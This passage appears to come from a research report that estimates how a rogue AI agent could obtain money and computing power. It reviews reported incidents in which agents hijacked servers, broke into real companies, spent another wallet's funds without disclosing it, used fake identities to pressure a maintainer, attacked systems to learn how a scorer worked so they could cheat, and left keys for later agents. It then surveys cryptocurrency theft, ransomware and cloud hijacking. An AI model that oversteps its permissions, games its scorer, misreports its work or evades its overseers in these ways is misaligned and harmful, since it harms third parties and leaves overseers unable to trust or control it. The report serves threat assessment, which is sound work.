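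The match in timing is good evidence that the traffic came from code the agent ran, but weaker evidence that the agent intended to mine cryptocurrency. An agent that unknowingly installed a package with a hidden miner might have left a similar trace, and the researchers quote none of the logs that could settle the question. They firmly attribute the mining to the agent and regard it as a side effect of learning to use tools.

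Their account gives no earnings and leaves out how many processors the agent diverted, for how long, and whose wallet would have received the coins, so readers can't use the ROME case to estimate what an agent could earn. The case does suggest that an agent may divert processors it already has for another purpose, without breaking into anything. An agent working inside any AI company is in that position. The model may not have come up with the idea of mining itself, since people have mined on hijacked computers for years and written a great deal about it.

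In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over computers belonging to Hugging Face, which runs the public site for models and datasets where some of Palisade's agents had downloaded Qwen. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve secret data as proof. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

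According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for the site. They gained full control of at least one underlying machine, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected logins for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging system. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access to several clusters of machines. They also stored stolen files in a customer's account at a second company and relayed traffic through a program run by a customer of the cloud firm Modal.

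The 41 workers amounted to very little computing power. Several workers can share a machine, so they ran on 41 machines at most. Even if the agents had held 41 machines for all three days from 11 to 13 July, they would have had fewer than 3,000 machine-hours, about what one machine provides in four months. Processing datasets doesn't generally require graphics processors, so these machines might not have been able to run a strong model. According to OpenAI, the agents used the workers to run commands, look for logins and fetch private files, while the models kept running on OpenAI's processors.

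A smaller episode in May came closer to hosting a model. In an unrelated training run, an agent found logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally published and used one to run a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. The program needed far less computing power than a model would.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

For METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

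In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for ExploitGym answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues conclude that stealing answers was probably not the main aim, because the agents had already worked out how to generate the secret data they were supposed to capture. They held back from submitting it because they believed the automatic scorer would read the record of each run and reject data obtained in the wrong way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted the data without the attack.

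Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit turned out not to be exploitable. This helps explain why they spent so much effort on cheating. On either reading of their motive, the servers and logins were a means to a passing score. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents were trying to earn money or keep themselves running.

The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified small parts of its own record. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but the researchers report that they disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free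 access to OpenAI's models.

The agents' coordination is probably more relevant to a population of rogue agents than anything they took. Hundreds of copies divided up a project that none could have managed alone, and worked on it for days. But they did this on a service that OpenAI ran and paid for. Agents scattered over hijacked machines would have to set up their own service for coordinating and keep defenders from shutting it down.

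### Logins from organisations that noticed nothing

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, the model broke into a total of three real organisations. Each time, its task was to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network, and the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access.

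Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs, all against one company whose web address happened to match the fictional target's name. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped because of that. In another test, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's public application. It stopped on its own when it realised that the machine was unrelated to the exercise.

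In the sixth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malicious code. The package sent the company's logins back to the agent, which used them to get further into the company's systems. The agent did not have to find any of these machines itself, and it had not known that the company existed. GPT-6 Astra attempted the same general type of attack in AISI's simulation.

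Anthropic found that the models broke in using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and did not discover any complex flaws. This supports the conclusion from AISI's ranges that the best models can break into neglected networks. The research model found one company it could enter among about 9,000 targets, which gives a rough idea of how many an agent may have to search. However, the model stopped after finding that company and may not have examined the other targets closely.

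If one in a thousand such victims (the illustrative share used earlier for Palisade's agents) had processors that could run the agent's model, an agent would need to scan about nine million targets for each usable machine. That is feasible, because scanning takes few resources and is easy to automate. The estimate is very weak because it rests on a single success, and the true figure could be many times higher or lower.

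### Worthless currency and a phone number

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. It had to install smart contracts on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose currency has no value. Installing a contract requires a fee even there. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any wallet it might find.

The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model then checked 362 addresses derived from recovery phrases (lists of words that unlock a wallet) that developers commonly use, until it found one with enough test currency. It spent some of that currency on its contracts. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes reasoning in which the model considered whether using the funds was ethical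 and decided that they were "effectively abandoned" and worthless in any case.

The model reported that it had finished the task but didn't mention whose currency had paid for it. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes this as hiding the act. OpenAI says only that the final response "did not disclose" where the funds came from, and a summary can omit that without any intention to deceive. Either way, the people supervising the model weren't told, and OpenAI discovered the incident only on 25 September, 91 days later.

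The case shows that a model may spend money that isn't its own when it needs a small fee to continue a task. It provides almost no evidence that an agent could steal real money this way. The model noted in its reasoning that anyone could take the funds at any time because the key was public. On the real Ethereum network, where the currency has value, other thieves would very probably have emptied such a wallet long before.

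Mythos 5 tried to get real money during the run in which it published the malicious package. It needed an account with the registry, which required an email address, and the email provider required a phone number. The model couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways to get money for one, all of which failed. It then found a free email provider that let it sign up, and continued.

Mythos 5 is one of the strongest hacking models anyone has tested, yet it couldn't raise the money for a phone number, which costs very little. This suggests that an agent starting with nothing may find the first few dollars surprisingly hard to get. The simulated thefts from smart contracts didn't test this, because the agents were given enormous starting balances. Mythos 5 soon found a way to do without money, though. METR's agents of 2023 often couldn't open an email account, so getting established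 online has clearly become easier for agents.

### Fake identities and a maintainer who refused

AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. It gave the agents a live internet connection so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

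In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The people who maintain such a project normally have to approve any change, so the agent researched them, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

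The agent also sent people messages and files to get them or their AI coding assistants to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected a trap and opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but warned that in several cases the agent had nearly succeeded and that its failure had depended on people being vigilant.

Together with Anthropic's package incident, this is the most direct evidence from live systems that AI agents may succeed by technical means before they succeed by social ones. Mythos 5 put code on 15 machines through a registry that published it without human approval, but failed when it had to persuade a human reviewer. Two episodes with different targets can't establish a general difference, especially since AISI thought the attempt to persuade the reviewer came fairly close. They do suggest that the model was more willing than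 able to deceive people. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, or specifically told it not to.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were more modest. OpenAI reports that the model reused a login that another company's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside internet services, and used one to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, though the set-up didn't work. AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

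### How long agents kept what they took

| Case | How long the agent had it | Who noticed first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining | Not given | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | During training |
| Test currency | Spent at once | OpenAI | 91 days later |
| Hugging Face's servers | About two days | Hugging Face | By 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Package online for about an hour; otherwise not given | The registry removed the package automatically; Anthropic found the break-ins | Up to about three months later |
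| AISI's live-internet runs | Up to three days | AISI's security monitoring | 28 July, within three days of the first action |

Most of the quick detections came from automatic alarms and checks. Hugging Face said its own AI played an integral part in detecting and investigating the intrusion, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer and found evidence of its own involvement three days later. On 27 July, Anthropic told the two organisations it could reach that Claude had broken into their systems. Neither had noticed anything, and the earliest of Claude's break-ins dated from April.

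Staff did not always remove an agent after noticing it. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal service at OpenAI. The next day, an alarm led staff to unusual agent activity in the company's research environment, but the staff on call judged that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept their access until 5 July, when OpenAI took the service offline.

The two days at Hugging Face are a poor guide to how long an intruder could have stayed. Wijk and colleagues found that activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. They don't know why so many runs ended then, but the testing schedule, as well as Hugging Face's defenders, limited how long the agents kept their access. An agent running on its own computers would not have had a testing schedule to limit it.

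The longest documented use was of a website, rather than money or computing power. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone could edit, as a private message board. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective had investigated the site. When the administrator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Agents had also posted about saving information in case their operators shut down individual agents.

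In several of these cases, what an agent left behind outlasted the agent. AISI's later agents took over accounts from earlier ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's own systems and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Component tests of persistence would miss this because they measure whether one agent can keep access to one machine. A group of agents can keep its access even if no single member lasts, as long as members leave logins and notes where others will find them, and a defender has to find everything they left. However, the agents in these cases were working on the same tasks in the same few places, which made it easy to find what others had left.

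### How often agents overstep

Agents took unsanctioned action in 8% of AISI's runs and in about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second. The two organisations' findings involve some of the same models, so most of the gap must come from the circumstances of the runs. AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's total covers runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it had any reason to.

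Even within one exercise, the rates are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs for AISI (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). But the runs were not independent, since some agents used what others had left behind, and one persistent agent took most of the 19 actions. These rates also don't show how often agents would overstep in ordinary use, because the testers had disabled safeguards that customers can't switch off, and most of the agents had instructions to hack something.

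There are almost certainly more cases than the known ones. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the company supervising the model in the test-currency case did not notice it for three months. Engadget also lists Australia's Medicare portal and several US federal agencies among the targets of agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. An agent that broke into a small firm with no security staff might well go unnoticed.

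It is hard to tell how much these agents understood about what they were doing. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and argues that its models mostly took real systems for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the date on the machines was 2026. AISI is uncertain when its agents realised that their actions were real. But mistaken beliefs can't explain all of the agents' behaviour. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a company was real, and OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

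In every case here except ROME's mining, the agents took servers, logins and currency to finish tasks they had been given. What ROME took had no apparent use for its task, but that case has the least published detail. A rogue agent whose task was to stay in operation would have the same reasons to take resources as the agents in the other cases. Those cases are therefore some evidence that agents will acquire resources when a goal calls for it, though not that they want to keep running.

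No agent in these cases had to pay for its own computing power or run its own model on what it had seized. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself to an outside system or deliberately tried to escape its test environment. When AISI's alarm went off, its staff ended every run within an hour. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Neither response would have stopped an agent running on an open-weight model that it had installed on a stranger's server.

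## Cryptocurrency theft and extortion by people

AI agents have so far stolen almost no money on live systems, but people have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency and extorted billions more from companies. These crimes give a rough idea of how much an intruder can earn and which parts of the work depend on other people. Most of the figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. TRM Labs and Chainalysis, which publish widely cited totals, sell cryptocurrency tracing services, so they benefit when crime looks serious and tracing looks effective. They also tend to revise their totals upward as they link more wallets to criminals.

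### What thieves took, and how

According to TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), thieves took $2.87 billion in nearly 150 hacks in 2025. Chainalysis put the total at over $3.4 billion (Fortune, 2025). Chainalysis also counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets, which probably explains part of the difference. A few thefts made up most of the money. By TRM's count, the theft from the exchange Bybit accounted for 51% of the year's total, and the five largest thefts for 70%. The average theft was $19.5 million, but the median was $1.3 million.

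In the first half of 2026, thieves took $972 million in 207 hacks, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026). Two April thefts, from the cryptocurrency projects Drift and KelpDAO, made up 59% of the total. The median theft fell to about $219,000.

TRM divides the 2025 thefts by cause. Its largest category, infrastructure attacks, covers stolen keys, compromised wallet software, misuse of staff access and tampering with the web pages people use to control their funds.

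| Cause, 2025 | Thefts | Amount stolen | Share of total | Average theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure attacks | 45 | $2.2 billion | 76% | $48.5 million |
| Flaws in contract code | 52 | $350 million | 12.1% | $6.7 million |
| Attacks on a protocol's rules | 25 | $277 million | 9.6% | $11.1 million |

The Bybit theft accounts for much of the first row, but even without it, infrastructure attacks would have brought in about half of the remaining money, averaging roughly $16 million each. In early 2026, they were again a minority of thefts, about 15%, but caused 76% of losses. SCONE-bench leaves out stolen keys and deception, so it covers the more common kind of theft but not the kind that brings in most of the money.

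These figures don't show how much of the money depended on deceiving somebody. TRM says social engineering often made infrastructure attacks possible, but so did weak access controls and break-ins to developers' machines, and it gives no separate totals. The largest thieves do rely on deception. TRM attributes two thirds of the money stolen in 2025 to North Korea, and Chainalysis says the country's main tactic is placing fraudulent IT workers inside cryptocurrency companies, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid found two of the four largest thefts of early 2026 began with approaches on LinkedIn that led to the people who approve transfers.

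An agent that avoided people could still look for flaws in smart contracts, but it would be competing for a much smaller sum. Attackers took $627 million through code flaws and protocol attacks in 2025. An agent that captured 1% of that would have made about $6 million. In the first half of 2026, thefts other than infrastructure attacks came to about $233 million. That includes a $24 million robbery by physical force, so contract exploits brought in at most about $210 million.

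Yet TRM counted 125 smart contract exploits in those six months, compared with 77 code and protocol attacks in all of 2025. The average theft fell from about $8 million to at most $1.7 million. TRM attributes the rise in attacks to the growing number of contracts and tokens. The figures also fit the argument that cheaper searching for flaws attracts more thieves without putting more money into the contracts. But some of the change may come from better counting of small thefts. The Block reports that another firm, Quill Audits, found 87 hacks of blockchain finance projects in the same half-year, fewer than TRM, but almost the same total loss.

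TRM said the April attackers appeared to have used AI to choose targets and design exploits, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). But TRM also describes both thefts as directed by a state, so they provide little evidence of what an AI agent could manage alone.

### The Bybit theft

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean hacking group that the bureau calls TraderTraitor. Bybit kept the coins in a wallet that required several employees to approve each transfer, and the employees managed the wallet through a web application from another company, Safe.

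The attackers reached Bybit through its wallet supplier, Safe. Safe traced the theft to malware on a developer's laptop, which gave the attackers access to the company's cloud account, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. They then altered Safe's web application so that Bybit's staff saw an ordinary transfer between two of the exchange's wallets. Approving it gave the attackers control of the wallet, according to NCC Group. Forensic investigators found no break-in to Bybit's own systems and no flaw in Safe's smart contracts, DL News reported.

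| Step | Did it depend on deceiving a person? |
|---|---|
| Infecting the developer's laptop | Possibly |
| Entering Safe's cloud account | No |
| Altering the web application | No |
| Getting Bybit's staff to approve the transfer | Yes, through a false display |

The attackers deceived people with a false display, without having to talk to them or impersonate anyone. An agent with poor social skills could in principle do the same. It would need to know how the exchange normally moved its money and make the altered application look right to experienced staff, but both tasks are closer to software work than to persuasion.

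The laptop's infection is harder to classify. Hackers can get malware onto a machine by exploiting a software flaw or by persuading the owner to run it, and North Korean hackers often use persuasion. If they did so here, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record may have required only one successful lie to one developer. Claude Mythos 5 got malicious code onto 15 real systems without persuading anyone, but failed to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept some. An agent with those abilities might infect a developer's machine by chance long before it could persuade a particular developer to run malware.

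The Bybit theft therefore shows that a mostly technical attack can produce an enormous sum. But it is a poor basis for estimating what an agent would normally earn, because it was a single theft by a state with experienced hackers.

### Ransomware and data extortion

An agent that breaks into an ordinary company usually finds no cryptocurrency to steal. Criminals in that position extort the company instead. They use ransomware to encrypt its files and demand payment to restore them, or they use data extortion, threatening to publish what they have copied, and many gangs do both.

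Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransom payments for 2025 and expected the figure to reach $900 million as it identified more wallets, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026). That total would be about the same as in 2024, although gangs claimed 50% more attacks. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, gives totals of about $1.1 billion for 2023 and $734 million for 2024. These totals come from reports by financial institutions and include some attempted payments. The fall from 2023 to 2024 followed police action against two of the largest gangs.

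Ransomware brings in more money than contract exploits do, but breaking in seems to account for very little of its value. Specialist hackers called initial access brokers sell access to company networks. The Record reports that the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, and Chainalysis traced only about $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025, under 2% of what the gangs collected. Much of the cheap access is hard to use, so the average understates what good access is worth. Even so, an agent that was excellent at breaking in would gain access that gangs can already buy cheaply. To sell that access, it would have to deal with criminal customers in a small market.

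Most of the income depends on getting the victim to pay. FinCEN describes victims, or firms acting for them, negotiating with attackers through websites that the attackers provide. It also reports that some attackers demand more after the first payment. Chainalysis found that a record low of 28% of victims paid in 2025. The security consultancy S-RM found that 24% paid, up from 14% the year before, according to DLA Piper (2026). Sophos (2026), a security company, gives 48%, but counts only victims whose data the attackers managed to encrypt. Each firm looks at a different group of victims, so they disagree even about whether the share who pay is rising or falling. In all three counts, at least half of victims don't pay, and most of their attackers are people with experience of extortion.

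Negotiating a ransom is easier than many other social tasks because the attacker communicates in writing, usually for a short time, and nobody expects it to prove its identity. But the victim has to believe that payment will help, and an unknown attacker has no record of keeping its promises. Even so, new groups do enter the business. TRM counted 93 new varieties of ransomware in 2025, and one new group, SafePay, claimed 452 victims, though TRM notes that revenue does not necessarily match the number of victims.

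An AI agent has already done much of this work for a human criminal. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how one person used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped break into the networks and decided which data to copy. It then studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a tailored threatening note. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

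In this case Claude also chose the amounts to demand and worked out how to frighten each victim, which suggests that an agent could handle more than the technical side of extortion. However, a person set the goal and gave Claude written guidance on how to proceed. Anthropic doesn't say whether anybody paid, so the case gives no evidence about how well the threats worked or how an agent would handle a victim who argued back.

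Seventeen such attacks might earn about $280,000 if 28% of the victims paid Chainalysis's 2025 median of $59,565, or about $1.2 million at S-RM's payment rate of 24% and average ransom of $296,000. Both estimates assume that an agent would do as well as established gangs. A much less persuasive agent might still cover modest expenses, because it would need only one or two victims to pay and could attack more of them with few extra resources.

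Anthropic ended this operation by banning the accounts. Police could still seize the servers of an agent running an open-weight model, and companies could refuse to pay it.

### Tracing and freezing stolen coins

A thief who steals cryptocurrency may not be able to use it. Blockchains are public ledgers, so anyone can see which wallet received stolen coins and where they went next. The ledger doesn't show who controls a wallet, but investigators can often work that out when the coins reach a company that keeps records of its customers' identities.

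Stolen coins are much easier to trace than to recover. Within days of the Bybit theft, the FBI published about 50 addresses that had held the coins and asked exchanges and other services to refuse transactions from them. By then the thieves had converted some of the money into other cryptocurrencies and spread it over thousands of addresses. The FBI expected them to turn it into ordinary money eventually.

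Recovery usually requires somebody with the power to stop a transfer. An exchange can block coins that it holds for a customer. The issuer of a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can block a wallet even if no exchange holds it. Bitcoin has no issuer that can do this. Stablecoin issuers have become more active in blocking wallets, especially Tether, which issues the most widely used stablecoin, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*. In one operation against an underground exchange network in Spain, authorities froze tens of millions of dollars in Tether's currency.

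Whether a theft succeeds often depends on how quickly defenders respond. TRM Labs runs a network through which more than 70 exchanges and other organisations share warnings about suspect wallets, and says it has cut response times from days to minutes. Chainalysis says that defenders of blockchain finance projects can now detect some thefts quickly and even reverse them, whereas a successful hack used to mean a permanent loss. Both firms sell such services, so their claims deserve some caution. But faster responses would be a particular problem for a rogue agent, because stealing from smart contracts would require the least contact with people.

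The yearly totals measure what thieves took. They therefore overstate what thieves could spend by whatever companies froze and victims recovered.

Tracing has not stopped extortion, however. Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the ransomware payments in FinCEN's data, even though its ledger is public. Gangs evidently find the risk acceptable. Many operate from countries where American or European police can't easily arrest them, so a traced payment may cost them some money without shutting them down. Police couldn't arrest an AI agent, but investigators could use its payments to find the machines it runs on.

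### Ordinary money needs helpers

Converting a large amount of cryptocurrency into money in a bank account generally requires dealing with someone else. A regulated exchange will ask for proof of identity and may recognise the coins as stolen. Criminals can use borrowed identities or go to brokers who ask fewer questions, but then they depend on other people.

Even North Korea's hackers increasingly pass stolen coins to professional brokers and underground bankers, according to TRM. Chainalysis estimated that criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). If a state with years of experience and a large staff uses professional launderers, an agent working alone would probably struggle to exchange a large sum without them.

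These helpers could also cheat an agent, which could hardly complain to the police. Some fail or turn out to be working with the authorities. TRM describes three such cases from its 2025 review:

- HuiOne Pay, a Cambodian payment service that handled billions of dollars a month, halted withdrawals by December.
- Canadian police seized the wallets of an exchange called TradeOgre, which locked its customers' balances.
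- American authorities arrested a man who exchanged cryptocurrency for cash, then secretly ran his service themselves to identify his customers.

A human criminal would most fear being identified. An agent might care less about that, but it would still lose its money.

### Spending the coins directly

A thief who wants to buy a house has to convert stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. A rogue agent may have little need to do this if it rents computing power from the cloud services that accept cryptocurrency.

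Some companies already supply other goods for cryptocurrency, including to customers under sanctions. TRM Labs found links worth over $37 million between a Chinese electronics reseller and the wallets of a Russian sanctions-evasion network. A Chinese freight company received $1.31 million in cryptocurrency from a sanctioned Russian exchange. Such sales show that legal risk doesn't deter every seller. However, people arranged them, and an agent that bought a processor would still need someone to install it.

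Renting servers is simpler, and ransomware gangs already rent them from companies that tolerate criminal customers. The Record reports that American and European authorities sanctioned or charged people behind several of these companies in 2025. An agent might not find what it needs there, because a server that hosts stolen files can be far less powerful than one that runs a strong language model.

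An agent would also need to move much less money than the amounts that give human thieves trouble. North Korea had to move $1.5 billion after the Bybit theft, while an agent could operate on a few thousand dollars at a time. One theft of the median size in early 2026, about $219,000, would pay for many months on a server that costs a few dollars an hour. Investigators would probably put less effort into tracing a theft of that size.

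An agent that spent stolen cryptocurrency directly could still be blocked or traced. A seller that checks incoming payments could refuse coins from a known theft, and a stablecoin's issuer could freeze the stolen coins before the agent spent them. Each payment would also leave a public record linking the stolen money to whoever received it. If investigators could identify the recipient as a hosting company, they would have a good idea of where the agent was running and whom to ask to switch it off.

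## Hijacked cloud accounts and computers

An agent that hijacked the computers it needed would not have to rent any, so freezing its money would hinder it less. Criminals have taken other people's computing power for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency and more recently to use AI models at their expense. Only some of what criminals take could run an agent's own model.

| What the thief takes over | What the thief gets | Could an agent run its own weights there? |
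|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers and household devices | Many weak processors | Rarely, and only a small model |
| A customer's account at a cloud company | Whatever hardware the provider lets that customer start | Yes, if the customer's limits allow graphics processors |
| A login or key for a paid AI model | Answers from the provider's model | No |

### Mining on other people's machines

Mining cryptocurrency is perhaps the most purely technical way to make money from a break-in, because the thief doesn't have to negotiate with the victim or find a buyer for stolen data. A mining computer makes an enormous number of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the currency's network pays new coins for correct ones. Thousands of weak machines can share the work because each guesses independently, and some currencies, including Monero, suit ordinary processors.

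Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, measured how much criminals had earned from mining malware. They analysed about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, including 1.2 million malicious miners. They extracted details such as wallet addresses from the samples and used these to group the miners into campaigns. They then added up the payments to those wallets, using public records from mining pools, which share rewards among participants. They linked over 4.4% of all Monero to illicit mining, and some campaigns had earned millions. These totals don't show what a single infected computer earns, because each sample is a file that could have run on any number of machines.

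There is only a rough estimate of what hijacked PCs could earn by mining cryptocurrency. *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (2019) calculates that 10,000 low-end PCs would mine at least $854 worth of Monero a day, or about 8.5 cents per PC. It also cites a study by the internet company Verisign that found a botnet of that size rented for $67 a day. The gap looks too wide, because a botnet owner who could make $854 by mining had little reason to accept $67. The renters may not have had the machines to themselves, the rental prices may date from before mining became popular, or hijacked PCs may mine for far fewer than 24 hours a day.

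Both studies are old, and coin prices and mining difficulty have changed a great deal since. The supply of new coins sets a more durable limit on mining income. Monero's network now issues about 432 coins a day, however many machines are mining. At $300 a coin, a price chosen only for illustration, all Monero miners together would earn about $47 million a year, and 4.4% of that would be about $2 million. Mining other currencies would add to the total, but as more agents mined Monero, they would increasingly compete with each other for the same coins.

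The hijacked machines would be much less useful for running a large model than for mining. Household computers can't easily split a large model between them the way they split mining, because they would have to exchange intermediate results over slow connections for every fragment of text. A hijacked PC could store a replica's files or run a small model. It could also run only the harness and send requests to a model running elsewhere, as the partial copies of the worm built by Guan and colleagues did.

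### Hijacked accounts at cloud companies

A thief who takes over a customer's cloud account can choose hardware from the provider's catalogue, and the customer gets the bill. Amazon's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes how, from 2 November 2025, an intruder used stolen logins with nearly full administrative rights to mine cryptocurrency in several customers' cloud accounts. The logins were valid, so the intruder didn't need a flaw in Amazon's own systems. Miners were running within ten minutes of the first access.

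Before starting any machines, the intruder checked the account's quotas, the provider's limits on how much a customer can run at once. It then set up 14 groups of machines, each set to start with 20 machines and able to grow to 999. Together they could start with 280 machines and grow to nearly 14,000. When the groups could get no more, the intruder started machines directly to use up the rest of the quota, so the quota was the limit on how much computing power it got. AWS doesn't say how large the quotas were, how many machines ran or what they earned.

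Some of the groups requested ordinary processors, and others requested graphics processors and specialised AI chips. One machine type on the list has eight A100 processors, enough to run Qwen3.5-122B, the largest open-weight model in Palisade's tests. Of the three kinds of theft, this one comes closest to what an agent would need. However, the intruder requested the graphics processors as spot instances, which are spare capacity that Amazon sells cheaply and can take back at short notice. A miner loses very little when Amazon takes a machine back, but a replica stops running and has to start again somewhere else.

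Palisade's researchers expected an agent to have trouble finding vulnerable machines with good graphics processors. A hijacked cloud account eases this problem because it may let the agent start such machines even if the owner has none running. Nobody has published what share of stolen accounts have a large enough quota to do this. The most useful accounts would belong to companies that already use many graphics processors, but those companies have good reason to monitor their spending.

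AWS noticed the campaign because the logins came from an unusual network and location, the intruder ran commands that were unusual for those accounts, and the machines contacted known mining services. An agent that ran a model instead of a miner would not set off the mining alarm, but it might well set off the others. AWS sells the monitoring service that it credits with the discovery, so its report may make detection look easier than it is for customers without such monitoring.

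### Charles Parks

The clearest figures for stolen cloud computing come from a case of fraud rather than hacking. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, Charles Parks defrauded two well-known cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing between January and August 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000.

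Parks gained less than 29 cents for every dollar of computing that the providers lost. A thief would probably do worse today. One of the currencies Parks mined was Ether, which people mined on graphics processors until its network stopped using miners in 2022.

For an agent, the $3.5 million in computing matters more than the $1 million from mining. An agent that controlled suitable graphics processors could run its model on them directly. If it mined on them and rented others with the proceeds, it would lose most of their value. If a server that can run a mid-sized open-weight model costs $3 an hour, $3.5 million would pay for about 200 of them for the whole eight months. The department doesn't say what kinds of processors Parks used, so he may never have controlled that much suitable hardware. If an agent had only ordinary processors, mining may be the best use it could make of them.

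Parks relied heavily on deception. He opened numerous accounts under different names, using email addresses from two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He told one provider that he was building a global online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the training company nor its students existed. With such stories he got the providers to approve higher levels of service, and he put them off when they asked about his data usage and growing unpaid bills. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) adds an allegation from the indictment that he tricked them into letting him pay later.

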